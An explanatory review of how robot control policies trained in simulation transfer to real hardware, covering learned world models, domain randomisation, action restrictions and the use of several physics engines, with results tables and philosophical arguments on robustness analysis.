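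The world models also underestimated how much small changes to a scene affect a policy's success. Zhang and colleagues picked 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed sharply. In 95.2% of comparisons, the models predicted too small a difference. Turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Only two of the seven models predicted any drop, and both predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

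Unlike Veo, many video models overestimate how well policies perform. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made real tasks look easier than they were. *GroundedDream* found the largest overestimates for the weakest policies, which narrows the apparent gap between good and bad ones. It suggests that this happens because the training data consist mainly of successful demonstrations, the same kind of cause as in Singh's audit.

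Adding failures to the training data reduces a learned simulator's bias toward success but doesn't remove it. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested a model on 231 failed attempts that were not in its training data. The model's generated video showed success in 58% of them, and in 45% after training that included failures. Its separate numerical estimate of success improved more: it was too optimistic in 71% of cases before and 28% after.

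A learned simulator that agrees well with the real world for one set of policies may not do so for another. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a simulator error. Rankings can also depend on the simulator's settings. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models ranked two robot policies in the wrong order when they generated each prediction in only two processing steps. The number of steps, like the time step of a physics engine, trades accuracy for speed.

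### More of the world, or only the recorded part?

A learned simulator can include effects that no programmer thought of. If a motor responds late or a handle bends during the recordings, and this changes the sensor readings, the network can learn the effect without anyone writing an equation for it. Amigo and colleagues, for example, did not have to model the box's flexible handle by hand.

A simulator network trained on recordings can learn only from the conditions in which they were made. Layzell's evolved circuits worked only while his oscilloscope was plugged in. A network trained on recordings of those circuits could have predicted their voltages accurately, but would have had no data on how they behaved with the oscilloscope unplugged.

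A physics engine leaves out many such details, but its equations also apply to movements that nobody has recorded. In Singh's tests, MuJoCo used the same laws of motion to compute the falls and the walking. The simulators for Swift and Ace combined the two approaches, so their physical equations still applied where there were no measurements.

The source of the recordings also matters. Li and colleagues first trained the Robotic World Model on data from a physics engine, so it could not learn real effects that the engine left out. The success of its policies on physical robots is partly evidence that the engine was good enough.

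General video models learn from much broader data. The Gemini Robotics Team edited images to create hazardous scenes, and a video model predicted that a robot told to grab a red block would touch a person's hand. The team staged the scene with props and saw the same behaviour. Such a model may also generate what usually happens instead of what the prompt describes. In *MiraBench* (2026), a prompt said that a robot tried and failed to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed the robot lifting it cleanly.

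An agent can still discover something new in a learned simulator, because the recordings need to cover only the individual movements, not the whole strategy. Amigo and colleagues' data consisted largely of unstructured play, which a policy could recombine into sequences that nobody had performed. A strategy that depends on an unrecorded effect is much harder to find. If engineers had recorded the warehouse robot only while it was trotting, a network would have little information about how much energy the robot's legs could store in a springy hop. It might miss the hop, as the engine with rigid legs did, or predict one that no real leg could perform, and the engineers would have to test the hop on the real robot to find out.

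## Does varying the simulated physics filter out its quirks?

Engineers usually know that some numbers in their simulator are wrong, but not which ones or by how much. Domain randomisation lets them train a policy anyway by drawing new values for quantities such as friction, mass and motor delay at the start of each practice run. A policy that depends on one exact value then scores badly in most runs. Muratore and colleagues' balancing policies rarely worked on real machines without randomisation. The method can remove an exploit that needs a particular value, but it has much less effect on one that follows from the simulator's equations, which stay the same in every run.

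### A slower gait that works on every floor

Let $\xi$ be the simulator's parameters, $\nu$ the distribution from which the software draws them, and $J(\pi, \xi)$ the score of policy $\pi$ under those parameters. Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the highest average score:

$$\pi_{\text{DR}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \nu}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

Suppose the warehouse robot must choose how hard to push off. Let $\rho$ be the horizontal force on its foot divided by the vertical force. The foot grips as long as $\rho$ is at most the friction coefficient $\mu$. With a gait that grips, the robot moves at $3\rho$ metres per second. With one that slips, it falls and scores nothing.

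In a single simulator with $\mu = 0.7$, the best gait has $\rho = 0.7$ and a speed of 2.1 metres per second, with no margin at all. If $\mu$ instead varies evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, the average score of a gait in that range is

$$\bar{J}(\rho) = 3\rho \cdot \frac{0.9 - \rho}{0.4}$$

The fast gait now falls on half of the floors and averages 1.05 metres per second. The best choice is $\rho = 0.5$, which gives 1.5 metres per second on every floor. On a real floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, this slower gait would work and the fast one would fall.

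The same averaging penalises a fragile exploit. If the robot's stamp worked only when friction lay between 0.69 and 0.71, it would succeed on 5% of the simulated floors. It would have to propel the robot forward at 30 metres per second on those floors to match the slower gait's average. An exploit that releases unlimited false energy might do that, so randomisation is safer when the reward is bounded.

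### From noisy simulations to a robot hand

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, and evolved neural networks that steered it round obstacles or towards a light. They repeated the evolution with different amounts of simulated noise and loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot. Behaviour carried over best when the simulated noise was similar to the real noise. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* draws the same conclusion from this study and an earlier one on noise.

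*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) then set out conditions under which a much cruder simulation would do. Jakobi separated the features of a simulation that correspond to something real and matter for the task from those that are artifacts of the programming. He varied the artifacts so much from trial to trial that a controller relying on them would score well only some of the time. He varied the real features enough to cover his uncertainty about them. A controller that scored well in every trial therefore had to depend on the real features alone.

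Jakobi tested this with a robot, hung from a gantry, that had to tell a triangle from a square by sight and move towards the triangle. Controllers that were reliable in simulation were also very robust on the real robot, despite extremely noisy conditions. He also evolved a walking controller for a legged robot with sixteen motors and reported that it transferred perfectly. To use the method, the programmer has to recognise which features are accidents of the simulation in order to randomise them.

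OpenAI later applied domain randomisation to a much harder machine, a five-fingered robot hand. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to turn a block in the hand to one target orientation after another. They rewarded it for reducing the angle to the target, with a bonus for reaching the target and a penalty for dropping the block. Across simulated episodes, friction ranged from 70% to 130% of its usual value, masses from 50% to 150%, and joint damping from 30% to 300%. The team also added effects missing from their MuJoCo model, including play in the motors, delays and small random pushes on the block.

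The policy found several grips that people use, including a pinch between two fingertips and a tripod grip, although it saw no human demonstrations and got no reward for any particular grip. It also learned to move some fingers to new positions while others held the block, and to use gravity to help turn it. For precise grips it tended to use the little finger, where people prefer the index or middle finger. The robot's little finger has an extra joint, so the policy had adapted a human grip to the robot's hand. These grips also appeared on the physical hand. People already knew them, but the policy had discovered something about fingers and blocks rather than about MuJoCo.

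To find out which kinds of variation mattered, the team trained five policies and ran each ten times on the physical hand. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took longer than 80 seconds to reach a target, or completed 50 rotations.

| Training conditions | Median rotations in a row on the physical hand |
|---|---|
| All variation | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical parameters | 2 |
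| No added delays, motor play or random pushes | 2 |
| No variation of any kind | 0 |

The team alternated between policies during testing, so wear on the hand can't explain the differences. However, they trained only one policy for each condition, and even the best one's results ranged from 1 to 50 rotations. The results are good evidence that variation helped this hand, but weaker evidence that it filtered out exploits, because the policy trained without variation may have had a sound way of turning the block but timed its movements too exactly for the physical hand. Variation also increased the simulated practice needed to reach the same simulated performance from 3 years to about 100.

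### Widening the ranges automatically

Choosing the ranges by hand took OpenAI months. For a later project, in which the hand turned the faces of a Rubik's cube, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice:

1. Start with a single simulator, calibrated to the physical hand.
2. Pick one parameter, fix it at the top or bottom of its current range, and draw the others at random.
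3. Run the policy there repeatedly. If it does well enough, move that limit outwards. If it does badly, move the limit back in.
4. Keep training on the resulting ranges, and repeat.

On the earlier block task, a policy trained with hand-chosen ranges for the simulated physics achieved a median of 1 rotation on the physical hand, while one trained for the same length of time with automatically set ranges achieved 11.5. The policy with the widest ranges reached 42, but it had also trained for longer and with more computing power. All three had a median of 50 in simulation, the maximum, so the simulated medians could not have been used to choose between them.

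Variation made an even bigger difference for vision. A network that estimated the cube's orientation from camera images had an average error of 4 degrees in simulation when trained without variation and 6.5 degrees when trained with it. On real images, the error was 129 degrees without variation and 8 degrees with it. Random guessing would give an average error of about 126 degrees, so the network that was more accurate in simulation did no better than chance on real images.

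### When does theory promise transfer?

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that randomisation can guarantee transfer without any real data. The proof assumes that the real world is exactly one of $M$ simulators, that each is equally likely to be used in training, and that training finds the policy with the best average performance across them. Let $g_i(\pi)$ be how far policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible policy in simulator $i$.

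Their argument starts from any policy $\hat{\pi}$ that falls short by at most $C$ in every simulator. Since $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ has the best average score, its average shortfall is no greater:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i(\pi_{\text{DR}}) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i(\hat{\pi}) \;\leq\; C$$

No shortfall can be negative, so each is at most their sum, which is at most $MC$. The real world is one of the $M$ simulators, so its shortfall is also at most $MC$.

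Chen and colleagues construct a policy that does well in every simulator by giving it a memory, so that it can use what has happened so far to judge which simulator it is in. In the warehouse, such a policy could test the floor with a few careful steps and then push off as hard as the friction allowed. Over friction values from 0.5 to 0.9, it would average nearly 2.1 metres per second, compared with 1.5 for the best fixed gait. OpenAI's hand also benefited from memory, achieving a median of 13 rotations with it and 3.5 without. After the hand had handled a simulated block for five seconds, researchers could predict from the contents of the policy's memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

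With rewards between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps, the resulting bound on the shortfall is proportional to

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

where $D$ limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The loss per step shrinks towards zero as $H$ grows, but slowly. With ten simulators and $D = 10$, and ignoring the unspecified constant, the bound is smaller than the highest possible score only after about 1.7 million steps. At the hand's rate of 12 decisions a second, that is more than a day and a half of uninterrupted work. The theorem also requires the robot to be able to recover from anything, whereas a hand that has dropped its block cannot pick it up again.

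When parameters vary continuously, the bound has the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real world in its denominator. Doubling the range of each of ten independent parameters cuts that probability about a thousandfold, and the guarantee weakens accordingly. A weaker guarantee doesn't mean the policy performs a thousand times worse, and OpenAI's widest ranges worked best.

More recent papers extend parts of the theory. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that the known bounds assume a finite set of actions, while most robots can vary their commands continuously. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) allows continuous commands for systems with linear equations, but it proves only that the training method converges, not that the resulting controller transfers. *SPiDR*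 (2025) shows that a policy can respect a safety limit on average across the simulators and still break it on the real system.

### Fitting the ranges to the machine

Engineers often combine randomisation with system identification, which means fitting the simulator's parameters to measurements of the target system. In *Enhancing Sim2Real Transfer for Torque-Controlled Robots through Real2Sim Dynamics Estimation*, Bargellini, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) recorded the movements of a seven-jointed Franka arm and used an evolutionary search to find friction and inertia values that reproduced them. They then varied friction by 10% and inertia by 5% around those values. Larger variations made training unstable, and smaller ones produced policies that generalised less well. The trained policy brought the physical arm close to its targets, but the paper gives no count of successes and failures.

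Robot-hand projects from late 2026 use both randomized physics and physics matched to the real robot. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) randomly sets the hand's friction between 0.2 and 1.0 and gradually introduces random forces during training. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) matches its simulated delays to those measured on the real robot.

Measurements can also determine the whole distribution. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) fit the distribution that makes recorded real movements most probable. They prove that with enough data, this distribution converges to the true parameters, provided that the real system belongs to the family of simulators and the recordings are informative. No method can distinguish parameter values that give the same predictions in every recorded situation. If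 the warehouse robot had only walked gently, with $\rho$ no higher than 0.3, its recordings would look the same whether the floor's friction was 0.5 or 0.9. The difference would matter once a search tried a harder push.

### Errors that every simulator shares

Randomisation changes only the numbers in the simulator's equations, so an error in the equations themselves survives, as with the stamping robot and its faulty floor. Switching to another physics engine would also change some of the equations.

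OpenAI's simulated hand had an error of this kind. In the 2018 simulator, the last two joints of each finger always bent by about the same amount. On the physical hand, as on a human one, the joint nearer the palm bends first. No setting of friction or mass would have made the simulated joints bend in that order, so Akkaya and colleagues rebuilt the simulated fingers with an extra tendon and pulleys, then fitted the new model to recordings. They report that the new model and its calibration improved performance significantly.

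Random disturbances can partly stand in for missing physics. Ace's engineers scored each serve on several recorded tosses without modelling what made the tosses differ. OpenAI's random pushes and delays had a similar purpose, and the hand did much worse when trained without them. But a random push imitates a fixed obstacle poorly. The physical hand had screw holes that sometimes caught the edge of the block, and the simulated hand had none.

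Wide ranges can also make a policy cautious. If the warehouse engineers extend the friction range down to 0.1 to include icy floors, the best fixed gait slows to 1.35 metres per second. The robot is then slower on good concrete but still falls on 44% of the simulated floors, including the icy ones, because a gait slow enough for the slipperiest ones would lose too much speed on the rest. A policy with memory could avoid most of this loss by testing the floor first, which may be why OpenAI's hand did better with wider ranges. Training under wide ranges from the start also took longer in OpenAI's tests, and the team suspected it would fail altogether on a hard enough task.

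### Choosing variations that break the policy

Randomly varying the simulation can miss the changes that would expose a policy's weaknesses. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for those changes instead. One language model writes and revises the policy, which is a computer program. A second reads the program for weaknesses and changes the simulated scene to expose them. For example, if the program locates an object only at the start, the second model might move the object halfway through.

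An adversary could win by proposing impossible scenes, so the researchers score each proposal by

$$U = (1 - s_0)\,\max(0,\; s_{\text{end}} - s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the program's success rate in the new scene before revision and $s_{\text{end}}$ its success rate two rounds later. A scene that the program already handles scores nothing, and so does one that it never learns to handle.

In simulated tests on twelve tasks, practice on the adversary's scenes raised success by 14.8 percentage points, while practice on randomly varied scenes lowered it by 0.3. The team then ran programs refined only in simulation on a real Franka arm, with 20 trials in each condition:

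| Real task | Without the second model | With the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a box | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Same, with the can hidden from one camera | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Same, with the box moving during the trial | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In a separate test, the second model proposed related tasks instead of obstacles. The resulting program succeeded in 74 of 80 trials on four new tasks, such as putting a strawberry in the box, while the original program failed every time.

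These differences are too large to be explained by chance variation between trials, although they come from very few programs. The adversary varied object positions, camera views and other parts of the scene, but not the equations of motion, so this method would not remove errors in those equations either.

### A fish with a speed limit on its tail

Engineers can also limit what the agent can do in the simulator instead of making the simulator more varied. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) did this in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* with a soft robotic fish at ETH Zurich. One motor pulls two tendons that bend the fish's tail from side to side. The researchers trained the fish's policy in MuJoCo with a simple fluid model in which the force on the fish depends only on its movement at that instant. This model leaves out the wake, the water that keeps swirling after a stroke and gives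 a real fish much of its thrust.

If the tail swings with amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$, its peak speed is $2\pi f A$, and the simulated thrust is roughly

$$F = c\,(2\pi f A)^2$$

The simulated thrust depends only on the product of frequency and amplitude, so a swing of 30 degrees at 1.3 beats a second produces the same thrust as one of 3.9 degrees at 10 beats a second. Policies that controlled the motor directly settled on small, fast strokes, possibly because the reward's small penalty for large actions favoured small movements.

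The researchers randomised the fluid coefficients by 20% in either direction. But changing $c$ changes the thrust of both strokes by the same proportion, so it doesn't push the search towards the larger stroke. The unconstrained policy still fluttered when they ran it in randomised simulations.

The researchers had fitted the fluid model to recordings of the real fish at 1 to 4 tail beats per second. For the final policy, they put a trajectory generator between the network and the motor. The network outputs a frequency, a steering offset and four numbers that shape the stroke, and the generator turns these into a smooth repeating movement. They capped the frequency at 4 beats per second during training so that the policy could not leave the range where they had checked the model.

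To test the effect of the cap, the researchers measured how the power in the tail's movement was spread across frequencies. In simulation, 97% of the power was below 4 beats a second under the capped policy, compared with 44% under the unconstrained one. Smoothing the unconstrained policy's commands with a filter raised its share to 93% when the fish swam forwards, but only to 68% when it swam backwards.

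The team ran the capped policy in an outdoor pool without further training. The fish came within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 static targets, and within 20 centimetres of 13. In eight more trials with disturbances, such as a prod with a stick, it came within 5 centimetres of five targets. It reached some targets almost directly behind it, at wider angles than any in its training. But it missed all four targets between 90 and 120 degrees to the side because it could not turn tightly enough. The researchers placed the targets by hand, so these counts don't give a general success rate.

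The flutter has appeared only in simulation. Maloney and colleagues write that "we never ran an unconstrained policy on the fish", so nobody knows whether it would have failed there. Their simulated comparison is also uncontrolled, because the policies trained with different fluid and motor models. The pool trials show that a capped policy can work after training in a crude simulator, but they don't show that it worked because of the cap.

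The physical fish also strayed from the range more than the simulated one did. At least 62% of the power in its tail movement was below 4 beats a second, compared with 97% in simulation. Part of the difference arose because the team had mistakenly set the cap to 6 beats a second for the pool trials, which made every commanded frequency 1.5 times too high. Correcting for that raises the figure to 77%, and the team could not explain the remaining gap.

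### What a restriction rules out

A cap on frequency excludes every fast stroke, including any that would work in real water. The flutter could be an exploit or an unfamiliar but effective way for this fish to swim. Similarly, the warehouse robot could lose its springy hop if its engineers allowed only the rhythms of a trot, however well they simulated its legs.

Randomisation is more permissive, because the search can still try anything and keeps whatever scores well on average. A penalty for unfamiliar states, like the one Li and colleagues used with their learned simulator, is in between. When the penalty was too strong, though, their policies mostly stood still.

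Restricting a robot's movement can improve its performance but make learning harder. OpenAI's robot hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist downwards, so Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a policy with that wrist joint locked. The median number of rotations on the physical hand rose from 13 to 28.5, although the team ran the two sets of trials at different times. But they had trouble training with the wrist locked from the beginning, and had to start from a policy that had learned with the wrist free, then lock the joint.

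Engineers can also loosen a restriction as they collect more data. Maloney and colleagues suggest measuring where their fluid model stops being valid and replacing the fixed cap with a more precise limit. A direct first step would be to make the real fish flutter and record how it swims. They could raise the cap if it moved as the simulator predicted, and otherwise use the recordings to find what the fluid model got wrong.

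## Does success in several simulators show that a discovery is real?

Domain randomisation changes the numbers in a simulator's equations but not the equations themselves, so engineers who distrust the equations often run the policy in a second simulator. If the warehouse robot's stamp works only because of how one engine pushes a foot out of the floor, it should fail in an engine that handles contact differently. Success in the second engine is evidence that a behaviour is real, but only to the extent that an exploit would have failed there. Philosophers of science call this kind of check robustness analysis, and they have studied it mainly in models of animal populations.

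### Independent lies

In the 1960s, a faithful model of several interacting species would have needed perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements. Biologists used simpler models instead, knowing that some of the assumptions were false. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) asked how they could tell whether a result came from the essentials of a model or from its simplifications. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He called the truth found this way "the intersection of independent lies", because a result the models share is less likely to depend on the simplifications in any one of them.

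His main example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. He reached it through three models. The first has only two environments, the second has a continuous range of them, and the third adds a gene with two variants, because the first two don't include genetics.

Levins also gave an example of agreement that he did not trust. According to one theorem, species that can multiply quickly have smaller average populations. It can be derived from the logistic equation,

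$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r x (K - x)}{K}$$

where $x$ is the size of the population, $r$ its growth rate and $K$ the number that the environment can support. A separate model of many predators and prey gives the same result. But in both models a high $r$ also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody had intended $r$ to mean. The result is also fragile. If outside predators remove a fixed share $p$ of the population per unit of time, the logistic population settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which rises with $r$. The two models had agreed because they shared an unintended feature, just as two physics engines might both reward the stamp.

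### Can false models confirm anything?

The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models proves little by itself. Weisberg (2005) sets out their argument in *Robustness Analysis*. If we know that at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply is true, but if we know that they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement is not evidence about the world. Every physics engine is false in some respect, so agreement among engines seems worthless on this view. Orzack and Sober also pointed out that Levins's models can't be independent, since he requires them to share an assumption.

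Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that a useful model is partly true and partly false. Let $C$ be the part that all the models share, $V_1, V_2, \dots$ the parts that vary, and $R$ the result. If $C$ implies $R$ in combination with each of the variable parts, then

$$C \text{ and } (V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or } \dots) \implies R$$

If the variable parts cover every possibility, one of them must hold, so $C$ alone implies $R$. For the robot's bounding gait, $C$ might include gravity, the weight of the trunk and the strength of the motors, while the $V$s are different treatments of friction. If the gait works under every plausible treatment, the engineers don't need to know which is right. But if $C$ also includes perfectly rigid legs, agreement among the simulators shows only that the gait works for a robot with such legs.

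*Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) argues that robustness analysis can confirm a result when the models' idealisations together cover the possibilities, which they do only sometimes. Physics engines are unlikely to meet this condition, because their developers chose contact models for speed and stability rather than to cover the ways a real floor might behave.

Weisberg's own reply is that robustness analysis discovers conditional statements. His example is a simple model of predators and prey, in which the average number of predators per prey animal is

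$$\rho = \frac{r b}{m}$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ the death rate of the predators, and $b$ the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$. If $r$ falls from 1.0 to 0.9 and $m$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, $\rho$ falls by a quarter, so the pesticide shifts the balance towards the prey. When biologists add a limit on the number of prey, the model's endless oscillations disappear but the effect of the pesticide remains. It also remains when they limit how much each predator can eat.

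The robust theorem is that, other things being equal, a pesticide favours the prey if the prey's growth rate mainly controls the number of predators and the predators' death rate mainly controls the number of prey. Weisberg accepts that comparing models doesn't confirm this theorem. Our confidence in it comes from earlier evidence that such equations can describe real populations. To apply it to a particular lake or forest, a biologist still has to show that the animals there meet the condition and that nothing else interferes. Houkes and Vaesen are more sceptical in *Robust!*, where they warn that robustness analysis may have limited or no value for evaluating models.

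Success in three engines supports the claim that the bounding gait works if the warehouse robot's legs are as stiff and its motors as strong as the simulated ones. The engineers have to measure the real legs and motors to find out whether they are.

### What a second simulator adds

*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) makes the optimistic case for using several methods. If each method misleads us with probability $p$ and the failures are independent, all $n$ methods mislead us together with probability $p^n$. Three simulators that each mislead us 20% of the time would then all do so together in 0.8% of cases.

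Bayes' rule shows how much depends on independence. Suppose that a strategy is equally likely to be real or an exploit, and that a real strategy passes a test in another simulator with probability 0.9. If an exploit passes with probability $q$, then after $n$ passes

$$P(\text{real} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{0.9^n}{0.9^n + q^n}$$

An exploit might pass 20% of the time if the simulators have different flaws, and 80% of the time if they probably share the relevant one:

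| Result | Probability that the strategy is real, if $q = 0.2$ | Probability that the strategy is real, if $q = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Two passes | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| One failure | 0.11 | 0.33 |

With a shared flaw, even two passes barely change the starting probability of 0.5.

The formula also assumes that, once we know whether a strategy is real, its result in one simulator doesn't help us predict its result in the next. This overstates the evidence from repeated passes if some exploits depend on an error that all the simulators share. Suppose half of all exploits depend on such an error and pass as often as real strategies, while the other half pass 20% of the time. One pass then raises the probability that the strategy is real to 0.62 and two raise it to 0.66, but no number of passes can raise it above two-thirds. After a few tests, nearly all the remaining exploits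 depend on the shared error, and testing in more simulators of the same type cannot expose them. Lehtinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, also argues that robustness can add support for a theorem without making it highly probable.

Full independence may be the wrong requirement. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that a new test is usefully different if it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier tests could not. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and suspected that their unusual shape was responsible. Other kinds of pollen moved too, which ruled that out. Powdered minerals also moved, so the cause could not be a vital force in living matter. As Schupbach points out in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, these experiments were nearly identical and could all have shared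 other faults. They were informative because each changed the suspected cause.

By this standard, an engine that differs from the first only in how it pushes a foot out of the floor is an excellent test of the stamp. An engine from another developer is a poor test if it treats overlapping bodies the same way, even if all its code is different.

Climate science has a similar debate. According to Schupbach, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd cites 14 climate models that all include rising greenhouse gases as a key cause of warming, and infers from their agreement that greenhouse gases cause warming in the real world. Whether agreement supports the models' detailed forecasts is more controversial.

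### What physics engines have in common

Most physics engines used to train robots share the same approximations: rigid parts, ideal joints and relaxed contact laws. Engineers also tend to load the same description of the robot into each engine, so a wrong mass or a missing battery model appears in all of them.

The engines differ mainly in how they calculate contact and time steps. Some approximate the cone of friction forces with a pyramid, and MuJoCo softens contacts. Testing in a second engine is therefore likely to expose a gait that slides along a direction in which the pyramid gives too little friction, but it could easily miss a sprint that needs more current than the real battery can supply, because both engines may give the robot unlimited power.

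### Training one policy in several engines

Engineers can also use several engines during training. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained humanoid policies to imitate recorded human movements in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis at the same time. Its software matches friction settings, motor models, gravity and robot descriptions across the engines as far as possible. The remaining differences come from features such as the contact solver, so this method also does not address errors in the robot description.

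They support the method with a bound on the reality gap. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance, over all states and actions, between the real and simulated distributions of the next state. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If $L$ limits how quickly the value of a state can change as the state changes, then

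$$|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)| \leq \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, L\, \Delta$$

Lei and colleagues then consider a mixture that draws each next state from a randomly chosen engine. They assume that some mixture is closer to reality than any single engine, which gives that mixture a smaller $\Delta$ and a smaller bound.

That assumption is stronger than it looks. If the real foot lands in one definite place, the distance between that place and a random mixture of the engines is the average of the engines' errors. An equal mixture of an engine that puts the foot 4 millimetres too far forward and one that puts it 4 millimetres too far back is still off by 4 millimetres, because the errors do not cancel out. Mixing helps if the engines make their worst errors in different situations. If one is off by 4 millimetres only during impacts and the other only during slides, an equal mixture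 has an average error of at most 2 millimetres in any situation. Mixing brings no such benefit if both engines are worst during impacts.

A smaller upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. The proof that the gap is smaller relies on some policy coming close to the bound for the best single engine. The theorem describes a simulator that can switch engines at every step, but in training each simulated robot stays in its own engine.

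The experiments are more informative. Lei and colleagues trained policies on 14 movements and tested them in all three engines and in MuJoCo, which they had not used for training. A policy failed if the robot's body was ever more than half a metre from the recorded movement on average. These were the success rates for three single engines and one pair:

| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
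|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| IsaacSim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 40% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Policies trained in all three engines succeeded about 56% of the time in MuJoCo. Lei and colleagues emphasise that this is 53 percentage points better than policies trained in IsaacSim alone, but it is only 6 points better than policies trained in IsaacGym alone. The published rates are consistent with ten runs of each movement. If each movement was run ten times, the three-engine policies succeeded in 79 of 140 runs and the IsaacGym policies in 70, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

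Mixing engines helped more in some other comparisons. Policies trained in IsaacSim and Genesis together did much better in IsaacGym than policies trained in either one, but slightly worse in MuJoCo than policies trained in Genesis alone. Training in one engine after another worked less well than training in all of them at once, apparently because the policies forgot what they had learned in the earlier engines.

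Lei and colleagues also compared mixing engines with varying the parameters of one. For a movement called Kobe, policies trained with randomised parameters in either IsaacGym or IsaacSim succeeded in MuJoCo 10% of the time, as did a policy trained in both engines. A policy trained in all three succeeded every time. This is only one movement, but the result fits the idea that a new engine can add variation that parameter changes miss.

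These policies were rewarded for copying a human movement, so they had little opportunity to invent an exploit. Their failures in other engines are therefore stronger evidence that they had fitted their commands too precisely to one engine than that the movements were impossible. Although IsaacGym and IsaacSim both use NVIDIA's PhysX, policies trained in one usually failed in the other.

Lei and colleagues took policies trained in several engines with randomised parameters and ran them on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. They report that every deployment succeeded without further training. But they don't give the number of trials and didn't run single-engine policies for comparison, so the test can't show that using several engines helped.

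### Training in one engine and checking in another

A more common practice is to train a policy in a fast engine, check it in another and then run it on the robot. *RL from Physical Feedback* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a language model that turns written instructions into humanoid movements. A separate policy tried to perform each movement in IsaacGym, and reinforcement learning rewarded the language model for movements this policy could follow without falling or straying too far. A second reward kept the movements faithful to the instructions by comparing each one with a recorded human example in one version and with the text in the other.

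The researchers then tested the movements in MuJoCo, without further training, on two collections of human motion called CMU and AMASS:

| Movements | CMU, IsaacGym | CMU, MuJoCo | AMASS, IsaacGym | AMASS, MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 43% | 43% | 48% | 45% |
| After, compared with recordings | 95% | 75% | 92% | 63% |
| After, compared with text | 97% | 61% | 90% | 66% |

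Before reinforcement learning, the movements did about equally well in both engines. Afterwards they did better in both, but only between a third and three-fifths of the improvement in IsaacGym carried over to MuJoCo. We would expect this if the search had favoured movements that suited IsaacGym in particular. In both collections, the version that scored higher in IsaacGym scored lower in MuJoCo, so testing in MuJoCo would have changed which version a team preferred.

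Yue and colleagues also trained a version without the reward for following instructions. On AMASS it succeeded 99% of the time in both engines, mostly by standing still. A real robot can stand still too, so this behaviour would pass in any accurate simulator. Testing in a second engine can therefore help expose errors in the physics, but not a misspecified reward.

It is less clear whether passing in a second engine predicts success on a robot. Yue and colleagues chose MuJoCo for the check because earlier work had found it closer to reality than IsaacGym. They also ran their system on a physical G1, but they report no success rates that can be compared with the MuJoCo scores. In Khor and Weng's small stepping test, also on a G1, MuJoCo scores poorly predicted which policies worked best on the hardware. That test included only policies that had finished training, so the check might still be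 useful for rejecting very bad ones.

### Parameters that fit only one engine

A policy can also fail in the second engine because nobody has tuned that engine to the robot. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that parameters fitted for one simulator may not carry over to another, because the two implement the physics differently. Their paper argues a position and describes one project, but does not measure how large the problem is.

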